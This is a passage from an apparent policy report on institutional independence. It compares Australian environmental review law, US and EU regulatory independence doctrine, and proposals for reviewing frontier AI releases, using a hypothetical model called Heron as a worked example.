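An override lets a minister set aside a body's decision or a legal test that would otherwise block a project. Australia's 2025 reforms, which had to be fully in force by 1 December 2026, created one called the "national interest proposal". The new rules normally bar the minister from approving a project that would have an "unacceptable impact" on a protected species or place. A project must also be consistent with the national environmental standards and more than make up for any significant damage that remains.

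Allens explains that a project can go ahead without meeting any of these three requirements if the minister declares it a national interest proposal. The minister must be satisfied that the project is likely to produce an outcome in the national interest. The law lists defense, security, strategic interests and agreements with other countries, but the minister may consider anything else. Fossil fuel projects do not qualify. The minister cannot delegate this decision to the National EPA.

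Officials might find that the copper mine near the wetland would destroy the last habitat of a protected bird. The minister could accept this finding and approve the mine anyway because the country's defense industry needs the copper.

Samuel had recommended such a power for rare cases where the public interest was demonstrable and the minister gave clear reasons, according to The Point's *What is national interest approval* (2025). *Draft MNES Standard Policy Paper*, a consultation paper on one of the new standards, also describes such cases as rare, and would allow a departure from a standard only where reasonably necessary to achieve the outcome. Environmental Justice Australia's *Submission Environment Protection Reform Bill 2025* (2025) asked Parliament to remove the new power or constrain it. Parliament kept the power, and because the grounds for using it are so open, how rarely it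 is used will depend mostly on each minister's restraint.

Under the override, a national interest proposal still goes through referral, assessment and a decision on approval, so the public can learn what damage the experts expect. An older power, the national interest exemption, can let a project skip the assessment. The minister can grant an exemption before the company has referred the project, and there may then be no finding to compare with the decision.

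The minister must publish reasons for using either power, but may leave out anything they believe it is in the national interest to withhold. The minister therefore decides both what the national interest requires and how much of the reasoning the public can read.

### Where American AI proposals put the decision

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would first have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, the official in charge of licensing the IVOs. Section 8(b)(4) gives the Secretary the final authority, whether or not the Under Secretary agrees. As in Western Australia, an expert official advises and a politician decides. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish the Under Secretary's advice, so the public might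 not learn that the two had disagreed.

The bill also does not require anyone in government to approve or reject a release beforehand. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish a report on it by the day of release. For very large developers, an IVO would report on the company's risk management at least every six months, and sooner if new evidence overturned an earlier conclusion. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public before any official had considered whether to stop it.

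Section 8(l) would also restrain politicians by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to repeat the Fable directive on that ground would have to go through the Secretary. The clause might not stop an official who gave a different reason, such as a serious but less immediate threat.

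OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes the compulsory CAISI evaluations mentioned earlier, but leaves the deployment decision to the developer. The evaluations would begin once CAISI has the expertise and staff for them. CAISI could recommend improvements, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

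None of the environmental arrangements leaves the decision with the company. If Yeelirrie had been reviewed under a plan like OpenAI's, Cameco would have received the authority's advice, published it, and then decided for itself whether to mine.

OpenAI also argues that representative government, not companies alone, should determine how society manages frontier risks. The two positions are compatible if elected politicians write the general rules and companies apply them to each release. But the plan has no rule forbidding a release after a bad result. If CAISI found that a model could shut down hospitals, the company could still release it, with some damage to its reputation and a risk of later liability.

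Other proposals would make the review binding. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's plan, contrasts that plan with Anthropic's framework from the same month. Anthropic modeled its proposed blocking power on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator. Its framework would also let the government reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

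In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also wants to keep any model that fails its review off the market. Sexton criticizes the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. The memo leaves open who should make that decision. CAISI would be the simplest choice, but the White House could interfere with its decisions. Private IVOs might be better protected from politicians, but developers would pay them, and under the bill the Secretary would still hold the power to restrict a model. Whoever decides, Sexton would put a time limit on each decision and make it as reversible as possible.

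### One disputed model under each arrangement

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron on 1 March. In the review body's tests, Heron breaks into a copy of a hospital network in 4 of 20 attempts. The developer objects that the copy lacked the monitoring software most hospitals use, and that Heron's safeguards would refuse such requests from ordinary users. The testers cannot settle the dispute by March. They want to limit access to security teams for the first 90 days. The minister wants an immediate release because a foreign competitor is about to launch a similar model.

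In a system like Western Australia's, the body publishes the test results, the developer's objection and its recommendation of 90 days. The minister reads all this and allows Heron's release on 1 March. If criminals use Heron against a hospital in April, the public will know that the minister was warned. That might make the next minister more careful, but it comes too late to help the hospital. A body on the Dutch model would only point out a gap in the evidence, since nobody had tested Heron against a properly monitored network. The minister could order that test or go ahead without it.

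Under Australian-style delegation, the head of the body prepares a decision that limits access for 90 days. The minister can let it stand, decide the case personally, or direct the head to allow general release after ten days. A minister in a hurry would probably prefer to direct the head, because the decision would go out under the body's name. Unless somebody published the direction, hospital managers would assume that experts considered ten days long enough to repair their systems.

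An independent panel hears from the testers and the developer and orders a new test on a monitored network. Heron now succeeds once in 20 attempts, and the panel limits access for 45 days. The minister can criticize the decision but not change it. If ministers control which models go to the panel, as they largely do with projects in New Zealand, the minister could have avoided the review by leaving Heron off the list.

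Suppose the panel refuses the release entirely, and the government responds as Britain's did, with a law that reduces the panel to an adviser. The law takes more than a year to pass, so Heron stays restricted until then, but the minister will decide whether to release its successor. A panel that expects this may approve Heron to keep its power to decide. The minister would then get the release they wanted without instructing the panel or changing the law.

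An override would let the minister legally release Heron on 1 March without abolishing the panel. If it worked like the national interest proposal, the panel's finding would remain on record alongside the minister's decision.

The outcome for Heron would vary as much under the American proposals. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could release Heron on 1 March and publish the hospital result along with its objection. Under the FRONTIER Act, Heron would probably also be released on time, because four successes against a poorly monitored copy may not amount to an imminent catastrophic risk. Sexton's binding check would delay the release until someone had decided whether the model was safe enough.

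### The case for letting ministers decide

The most familiar argument for letting ministers decide is that voters can remove them, whereas panel members may keep their posts even after a terrible decision about Heron. Britain's coalition government relied on this argument when it abolished the commission. The argument has force because a release can affect millions of people who never agreed to the risk.

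Elections are a crude check on single decisions. Western Australians voted out the state government in March 2017, two months after its minister, Jacob, approved the Yeelirrie uranium mine. The new government opposed uranium mining but let the approval stand. The problem is worse with open weights, because a new government could not recall the model.

Voters also need to know who decided and what that person had been told. Conflicting accounts of GPT-5.6's release left both unclear. Voters cannot easily punish anyone at the polls for a decision that nobody admits making. Accountability is therefore a good argument for having a minister sign a public decision after reading public advice, but it does not support private requests or directions to a delegate.

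Ministers may also know things that the body does not. Intelligence services might have learned that a hostile group plans to attack hospitals in March, which would make even a 5 percent success rate alarming. OpenAI says no private company can match the federal government's classified intelligence, and Sexton would require reviewers to consult the agencies that hold such information.

This mostly shows that some of the body's staff need security clearances. Getting intelligence to the people who test models is difficult even inside government. Khan notes that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form, and suggests that setting them up may be harder than gathering the intelligence. Some secrets will still be too sensitive for a panel, and an override could cover those cases. But as with the Fable directive, outsiders cannot tell a genuine secret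 from an excuse. At a minimum, a committee of legislators with security clearances would therefore need to examine any override based on secret evidence.

The strongest argument for giving ministers the final decision is that it depends partly on value judgments. Testers can estimate how often Heron will break into a hospital network, but tests cannot determine how much risk to hospitals is worth accepting for faster medical research or a lead over a competitor. Technical experts have no special authority to make that judgment on everyone's behalf.

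The FRONTIER Act asks IVOs to judge whether developers provide adequate protection, which it defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Private firms would thus weigh benefits against lives, while the Secretary would rule on whether a danger is imminent, which is much closer to a technical question. This division is odd if value judgments belong to politicians, since the Secretary should then weigh the benefits and risks, and the IVOs should, roughly speaking, assess whether a danger is imminent.

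Politicians can also settle such questions in advance. Britain's policy statements did this for infrastructure, and Australia is trying it for nature. Environment minister Watt announced in *First National Environmental Standards set amid ongoing EPBC reform* that decisions by the National EPA would have to meet the new standards. For AI, a legislature could require restricted access for any model that passes a certain test of hacking ability. The body would then apply the rule to Heron without deciding how much society should value hospitals. Such a rule would also protect developers from favoritism, since politicians would write it before they knew which company it would hurt.

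Such a rule is harder to write for AI than for wetlands, which biologists have studied for generations. Khan points out that there are no agreed tests for loss of control or for AI's ability to improve itself, and that even measures of hacking and weapons risk remain unsettled. A vague standard would leave many of the value judgments to the body, so the case for letting ministers decide is stronger here than in environmental law, at least for now.

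This suggests different arrangements for different risks. Where legislators can write a usable standard, perhaps first for hacking, an independent body could apply it. The body's decision could be overridden, but its finding would stand. For risks that nobody can yet measure well, it is easier to defend the Western Australian arrangement, in which a minister decides only after the body has published its advice. The Australian model of delegation suits neither case, because it lets a minister decide while the public believes that experts did.

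## Legal protection against ministerial direction

The minister can direct the head of Australia's National EPA on project approvals because those powers belong to the minister. Where the agency has its own powers, its chief executive has several legal protections against political pressure. The law creating the agency includes most of the protections regulators usually get, but not the independent board that environmental groups asked for. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled that a major regulator could not have one of the strongest protections, a rule against dismissing its leaders without good reason.

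### The no-direction clause

A no-direction clause bars a minister from telling a regulator how to use its powers. The National EPA's clause is section 14 of the *National Environmental Protection Agency Act 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). Allens describes the section as freeing the chief executive from ministerial direction. If the body reviewing Heron had such a clause, the minister could not lawfully order its head to allow general release after ten days. If the minister gave the order anyway, the head could refuse and show it to a court or a parliamentary committee.

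Section 14 does not cover delegated powers, and ministers rarely decide on projects themselves. In 2023–24, officials made 98.6 percent of decisions on referrals, approvals and changes to conditions, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Environment Protection Australia*, part of a Senate inquiry into a 2024 forerunner of the law. If the minister delegates the same work to the National EPA, section 14 will not protect those decisions.

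The 2024 bill was stronger on this point. The Law Council of Australia understood it to let the chief executive use even delegated powers without any direction. Business groups wanted delegation to keep working as it did inside the department, where officials answered to the minister. The 2025 law largely gave them that. The Environmental Defenders Office, a legal charity, objected in *EPBC Act reforms make it to Parliament* (2025) that the change "significantly undermines the independence of those decisions".

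A no-direction clause can also protect someone who still works for the minister's department. The *Environment Information Australia Act 2025* (Parliament of Australia, 2025) protects the official who prepares the national report on the state of the environment. Britain could do the same for the AI Security Institute without building a new agency, by protecting its head's test findings from ministerial direction and leaving everything else under the secretary of state. But the department would still control the head's staff, budget and next promotion, so an official who published an embarrassing finding might later be denied a promotion without anyone being able to prove the connection.

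### Choosing the chief executive

A minister who cannot direct the head of a body can try to appoint someone who already agrees with the government. In Australia, the Governor-General appoints the National EPA's chief executive, normally on the government's recommendation. The government named John Bradley as the first chief executive on 12 June 2026, according to Smart Water Magazine's *Australia appoints inaugural CEO*. The 2024 bill set qualifications for the job, but a government can usually find several qualified people and choose the one whose views it prefers.

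The political scientist Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. New leaders were more likely to have ties to a governing party when their agency had more formal independence. A stronger no-direction clause may therefore lead a government to appoint a more loyal chief executive, because it will have less control later.

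An outside panel can limit the minister's choice by drawing up a shortlist, and a legislature can refuse to confirm a bad candidate. The government can avoid both checks by leaving the post vacant and relying on an acting head. Section 46 of the Australian law allows acting appointments. An acting head usually has no guaranteed term and may want the permanent job, which makes it harder to refuse a minister's request.

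### Fixed terms and dismissal

A fixed term lets the head of a body stay in office when the government changes. Bradley's five years run until mid-2031, well past the next federal election, due by 2028. Allens notes that a chief executive can serve a second term, for a maximum of ten years. Reappointment weakens the protection, because someone who wants another term has reason to please the minister near the end of the first. A single term of seven or eight years would avoid this. In 2024, some businesses instead proposed three-year terms with up to two reappointments, so the chief executive would have needed the government's approval twice in nine years.

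A fixed term gives little protection if the government can end it early. Section 52 deals with termination, and the corresponding part of the forerunner bill listed the circumstances in which the appointment could end (Parliament of Australia, 2024). Industry groups wanted to add maladministration and failure to consider the minister's written expectations. *Environment Protection Bill*, a page by the right-wing populist party One Nation, calls the chief executive "almost impossible to remove". This is a fair worry for AI as well, because an honest, hard-working head of a review body could badly misjudge one model after another without giving any legal ground for dismissal.

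A government can also invent a ground for dismissal. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered President Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, Trump wrote that he had reason to believe Cook might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. The government argued that only the president could judge what counted as cause. The Court disagreed. It let Cook stay in office while the case continued because Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to respond.

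The majority also set a substantial threshold for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, a governor would vote knowing that any past mistake could become a pretext for dismissal. The same applies to someone deciding on Heron. A removal clause for an AI body should therefore list work-related grounds, require notice and a hearing, and let a court review the reasons.

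### The missing board

If an agency has a board above its chief executive, a minister who wants a different decision has to influence a majority of the board's members, some of whom an earlier government may have chosen. The National EPA has no board. Its chief executive can choose whether to set up an advisory group, but must consider the group's advice if there is one.

In July 2024 EDO (2024) drafted amendments for a board that would appoint the chief executive, set long-term strategy and report on the chief executive's performance. The ban on directions would have covered the board too. An alliance of more than 70 environmental groups also objected to a chief executive appointed on the minister's recommendation alone. WWF-Australia pointed out that every other major environmental regulator in the country had a board, as did some members of the governing party, through the Labor Environment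 Action Network. The Law Council worried more generally about giving so many complex decisions to one person, whom nobody would oversee and who might give in to industry as easily as to a minister.

The Business Council of Australia argued that a board would spread responsibility among several people and leave voters unable to hold the agency to account. It also feared that a body with an environmental mission, free from direction, would neglect jobs and investment. The point about responsibility is the stronger objection to a board. If seven members and a chief executive all helped decide to release a dangerous model, each could blame the others. The objection about jobs and investment applies to any independent decision-maker, with or without a board, and the answer is to write the balance between nature and the economy into law.

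The independent MP Sophie Scamps tried again on 6 November 2025 with *Ensuring the CEO of the EPA is independently appointed (EPBC Amendment)*, which proposed that a board of up to seven members select the chief executive. The government would have to advertise each board seat publicly, and an independent panel would interview candidates and shortlist three. The minister would choose each member from the panel's shortlist and pick the chair. Scamps argued that the public would distrust a chief executive who seemed to owe the job to political connections.

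Parliament created the agency without a board. The bills became law on 1 December 2025, although a Senate committee had until 24 March 2026 to report on them, according to the Parliamentary Library. Senator David Pocock, who wanted an independent board, said that many of his amendments were not ready in time because the government had "rammed" the bills through, according to Canberra Daily's *ACT reactions to environmental law reforms*.

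A board also needs protection because a government can fill it with allies as seats become vacant, or change the qualifications for membership. In *Independence of the EPA*, the Conservation Council of Western Australia wants a provision on "industry and commerce" removed from the rules for appointing the state EPA's board, or candidates considered under it to meet additional criteria.

### Statements of expectations

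Australian ministers can also write to a regulator about how they want it to work. Section 16 of the National EPA's law allows the minister to issue a statement of expectations, and under section 17 the chief executive answers with a statement of intent, which the law firm JWS (2026) says is compulsory. Under the 2024 version, the minister's statement could guide the agency but not direct it, and the environment department told senators that both documents would be public.

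Some expectations are harmless, such as asking a regulator to clear a backlog or answer letters within a month. Requests like the one in Watt's *Addendum to the Ministerial Statement of Expectations* (2026) are harder to judge. The addendum, which the environment minister sent to the Director of National Parks in March, applied a government-wide policy that regulators should "better balance risk mitigation with efficiency, growth and dynamism". The head of an AI review body who received that request could legally test Heron exactly as before, but would have to reply, knowing that the same government would later decide on reappointment.

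Since October 2024, Western Australia's environment minister has been able to choose the topics of a statement of expectation, and the Environmental Protection Authority must have regard to it. The minister has also told the authority to report each year on how it has done so, according to WA EPA's *Statement of Expectation*. The conservation council wants to limit these statements to procedure, such as the order in which the authority handles proposals, and to prevent them from mentioning outcomes, timeframes, the environmental factors to consider or particular projects.

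A limit of this kind would suit AI, but the review body should also set the order of its reviews, under a rule published in advance. A mine's review can usually wait a month, but in AI a month may decide which company leads the market. A minister who set the order could give one developer's model several weeks' start over a rival's without changing any findings.

### What Trump v. Slaughter decided

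All these protections depend on the body's head being able to refuse a minister without being dismissed. The heads of most US federal regulators probably can no longer do this. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the rule that limited the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

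The US Federal Trade Commission has five members with seven-year terms. Under the statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

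Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president. Because officials who use that power act for the president, he reasoned, the president must be able to remove them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues companies in court. The majority considered all three to be executive power and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, dating to the first independent agency in 1887.

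The majority defended its ruling with arguments familiar to supporters of ministerial decisions. It argued that voters know whom to blame when a president controls officials, and warned that agencies freed from the president often become more dependent on Congress. The first argument works only when voters can see who decided, as the release of GPT-5.6 showed.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court held five to four in Cook's case that protecting the bank's governors from removal without cause is constitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The majority reasoned that the first Congress had kept the First Bank of the United States free from presidential control in 1791, and that the Federal Reserve followed that tradition.

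An AI review body has no such history. It could argue, as central banks do, that even a suspicion of political interference would damage its work. That argument alone would probably not persuade the Court, because it also applies to many regulators that the Court left unprotected.

### What Congress can still do

A federal body that could block or restrict a release would almost certainly exercise executive power, since it would enforce a law against private companies. The president could therefore dismiss its head for refusing to clear a model from a friend's company. *Slaughter* was about removal, not no-direction clauses, but such a clause would give little protection to a head whom the president could dismiss at any time.

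The ruling is less restrictive for a body that only investigates and reports. The majority accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could set up an AI testing office modeled on the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The office could test models that developers shared and publish the results, and the president probably could not dismiss its head. If CAISI cleared Heron and the congressional office found that the model could attack hospitals, the White House would have to explain why the findings differed.

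This office could not delay Heron. It also might not be able to force a developer to hand over a model, since a court might see that as enforcing a law against a private company. And it would need intelligence from agencies that the president controls. The office would probably be good at exposing political interference but could not stop it.

Congress can also make it harder for an executive agency to act for one party alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several options, including Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes. If an AI commission had five members, three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to clear a model, the president could fire the two opposition members, as Trump did at the FTC, but the remaining three could not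 clear a model.

The service warns that such rules can slow or stop an agency's work. For AI, much depends on whether a developer may release a model when the commission cannot act. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If the same rule applied to the commission, a president who wanted every model released could fire enough members to stop the commission from voting. Requiring four votes would protect the public only if a model had to stay restricted until it received them.

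The law on removing lower-ranking officials is also unsettled. In earlier cases, the Court let Congress restrict the removal of some officials whom department heads appoint, and it did not say in *Slaughter* whether those decisions still stand. Congress could therefore try to protect a chief tester appointed by the Commerce Secretary from removal. This may be the best protection inside the executive branch, though the Secretary would still supervise the tester.

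### A FINRA for frontier AI

Another option is to put the reviewers outside the government. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body, writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year.

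Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a related proposal (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and the SEC would supervise the new body. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) explains the choice by calling the SEC the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to industry bodies and oversee them. This seems too strong, since Congress has created similar arrangements under other agencies for the electricity grid and horse racing. The White House Accord of September did not create such a body.

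Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, makes the best case that a review body could resist political pressure. Thomas accepts that after *Slaughter* any federal supervisor will be under political control, so relies on the private board for independence. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent members would outnumber those from industry by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

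Suppose the board limits Heron to security teams for 45 days and the president wants it released at once. The president cannot fire the board but can fire SEC commissioners who refuse to help and appoint others who will. The new commissioners could overturn the decision on appeal, reject the body's next budget or rewrite the rule behind the decision. The SEC can already "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises.

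The board would have more protection than CAISI has, but it would not be independent. To change an outcome, the president would need an official SEC decision, which would take longer than an informal instruction and which a court could review. This is a gain if the law requires the SEC to give its reasons in public. But the board may give in to the mere threat of such a decision, as a panel that fears abolition may.

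Congress could not fix this by freeing the board from the SEC. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government may not give private parties binding public power without keeping control over how they use it. Thomas notes that a private body's rules cannot take effect without government approval, and that some courts also require the supervising agency to have the power to change them. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the national horse racing authority because the FTC could not change the authority's rules, and Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC reviewed the decision. A private AI body might likewise have to wait for SEC review before enforcing an order to stop a release.

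One of the two doctrines requires a government supervisor with real control over the private board, and *Slaughter* gives the president control over that supervisor, so the president could control the board indirectly. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to listed subjects and require public comment, written reasons and judicial review. These limits look more secure than rules against dismissal, because the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

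The board must also stay private in practice, not just in name. In 2002, Congress set up an accounting oversight board as a private nonprofit whose members the SEC appointed. In 2010, the Supreme Court treated those members as government officers and struck down their double protection from removal. Members of an AI board could lose similar protection if the government appointed them.

Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor, since it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor out of CAISI, inside the Commerce Department. That would solve the expertise problem but give control to the department that forced Fable 5 off the market. Thomas also suggests starting now with a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president organize industry for national security. The agreement might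 produce good testing rules, but it would depend on the president's sponsorship, and no statute would protect the board.

### Licensed assessors and state agencies

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would also be private, so the president could not dismiss their staff. But the Under Secretary for AI Security would license them, and an official could use this to put pressure on an IVO whose reports displeased the White House. Having several IVOs would help, because a politician would need to influence more than one. IVOs would raise less of a nondelegation problem than a FINRA-style body, since only the Secretary could restrict a model. For the same reason, an IVO could not hold back a dangerous model if the Secretary refused to act.

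States have more freedom because *Slaughter* interprets the part of the Constitution that creates the presidency, so it does not govern state agencies. California already protects the members of its Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity and other services. The governor appoints them for staggered six-year terms, but only the legislature can remove them, and only for listed reasons by a two-thirds vote in each house. A state could give an AI commission the same protection.

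California's frontier AI law leaves enforcement to the elected attorney general. New York's law places its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints. Even a well-protected state commission would lack access to classified intelligence and could not prevent another federal directive like the one against Fable. Congress could also override the law that created the commission. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

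### "Complete independence" in Europe

The European Union's highest court has taken nearly the opposite view from the American one. A 1995 EU law required the authorities that enforce data protection to act with "complete independence". In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken this rule by letting its states supervise the authorities that checked how private companies handled personal data. The risk of political interference was enough, without proof that any had occurred, because it could lead to "prior compliance", in which officials act on what they expect the government to want. The judges also noted that a state government might have reasons to be lenient with a company, such as wanting access to its data or hoping to help the local economy.

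Germany argued that democracy required ministers to oversee these authorities. The Court replied that democratic control could take other forms. Parliament or the government could appoint the heads, parliament could set the authorities' powers and require reports, and judges could review the authorities' decisions. A government that applied this ruling to AI could choose who ran the review body but could not supervise its decisions on particular models.

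Austria lost a similar case in 2012, even though its law included a clause barring instructions to the authority. The authority's manager was an official of the Federal Chancellery, its staff worked for the Chancellery, and the chancellor could demand information about any aspect of its work. The Court found that freedom from instructions was necessary but not sufficient for independence. By that standard, a clause protecting the head of Britain's AI Security Institute from ministerial direction would not be enough while the institute remained part of a ministry.

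Hungary tried to avoid the rule by replacing its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority and ending the commissioner's six-year term more than two years early. In 2014 the Court ruled that a government may change its institutions but must let the current head serve the full term. Britain would have faced the same problem when it abolished its planning commission if EU law had required that commission to be completely independent.

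These rulings do not protect the people who supervise frontier models in Europe. Under the AI Act, national authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but the act gives the supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission. The Commission is legally independent of national governments, so a French or German minister cannot instruct the AI Office, but the commissioners can, and they also want Europe to have a successful AI industry.

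### Does legal independence work?

In 2005, the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi compared the statutes of regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors. Regulators of markets such as telecommunications and electricity tended to have more formal independence than regulators of the environment, food safety and medicines. Environmental agencies are therefore not the strongest legal model for AI lawmakers, even if they have more experience with disputed projects. Stronger legal protection against direction is useful, however, only if the regulators that have it act more freely in practice.

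In Martino Maggetti's 2007 study of 16 European regulators, statutes explained little about how freely the agencies acted. Older agencies tended to be freer, as did those that worked closely with their counterparts abroad. Agencies also tended to be freer where several political actors had to agree to change the law.

Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop studied a larger group of agencies and reached a more encouraging result. Agencies with stronger legal protection were also freer from politicians in practice. This result may differ from Maggetti's partly because the studies measured independence differently. Maggetti used surveys, which can pick up quiet pressure. Hanretty and Koop used data on who leads an agency, which can miss a chief executive who keeps the job by doing what the minister wants.

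Research on central banks, which have been studied much longer, suggests that how well a statute protects independence depends on the country. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared legal independence with inflation in up to 72 countries. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often the head of the central bank changed was a better predictor of inflation. Where politicians often ignored the law, its wording was a poor guide to how the bank behaved.

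This evidence supports giving an AI review body strong statutory protection, but not relying on statute alone. A new body would lack the age and reputation that seem to have protected the older regulators Maggetti studied, and it might face its most valuable and most political case in its first year. Working closely with foreign testers could partly make up for this. If British and American testers had both examined Heron, a minister who wanted a softer finding would have to persuade both governments' experts.

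## Who pays for the review and who chooses the testers

A minister who cannot direct or dismiss the head of a review body can still cut its budget until it has too few people to test anything. A developer can also weaken the body without changing its statute, by paying for its work, lending it staff or offering its testers better jobs. The best evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors lied far less often once the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them.

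### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year. It received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its British counterpart receives about eight times as much, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six and says the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The ratios may differ because the American figure is uncertain, since Sexton gives CAISI's budget as $15 million.

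Both parties in Congress want to spend more on CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would make CAISI permanent and authorize $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that sum because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost. Sexton also wants at least $100 million. Even if the bill passes, Congress must still approve the money each year, so a government with a majority could withhold CAISI's funding after a report it disliked.

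In April, the White House also removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realized Burns used to work for Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency became acting director.

More recently, CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously. Critics fear that the White House will soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring CAISI more money. If those others are right, CAISI could gain the staff it needs by giving up some of its independence, a trade that a body with its own income would not have to consider.

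A body that cannot afford enough experts may borrow them from other departments. A cyber specialist on loan from the Pentagon already has a security clearance, but the Pentagon still controls their promotion and can recall them during a review. The EU's highest court ruled against Austria partly because of a similar arrangement.

### Four ways to pay for a review

| Funding | Who pays | Who gains influence |
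|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Taxpayers | Ministers and legislators who set the budget |
| Statutory levy | All covered developers, under a formula set by law | Legislators who can change the formula, and the largest payers |
| Cost recovery | Each developer, for the work on its own model | Developers, who can bargain over fees and deadlines |
| Direct payment | A developer, to an assessor it has chosen | The developer |

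A levy spares the body a yearly budget fight, but only if the money arrives automatically. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget, and its director decides how much to request, up to a legal limit. In February 2025 an acting director chosen by President Trump requested nothing for the next quarter. Since *Slaughter*, a president could probably install a director who would do the same at an AI review body.

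Levies also create dependence when one company pays a large share. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the federal Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised. One of them, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue. Banks could also switch to another supervisor and pay their fees there instead. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. An AI developer could not switch if there were only one review body, but with half a dozen companies paying, the largest might easily supply a third of the budget. The law should therefore make the levy compulsory and let the body keep a reserve.

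Under cost recovery, the developer pays for the hours that reviewers spend on its model. American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration fees of this kind since 1992. The money let the agency hire more reviewers and decide faster, but the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal of the program. AI developers would have even more reason to bargain over deadlines, given how much a month's delay can cost them.

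The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would charge large developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them, which is a small task. The fees would not pay for licensing IVOs or preparing emergency orders, so a president who disliked that work could propose a smaller budget for it.

A developer has the most influence when it pays the assessor directly, because an assessor that displeases it may lose the next contract. Gujarat's auditors were paid this way for more than a decade before anyone measured how often they reported truthfully.

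### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled wastewater and chimney emissions, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

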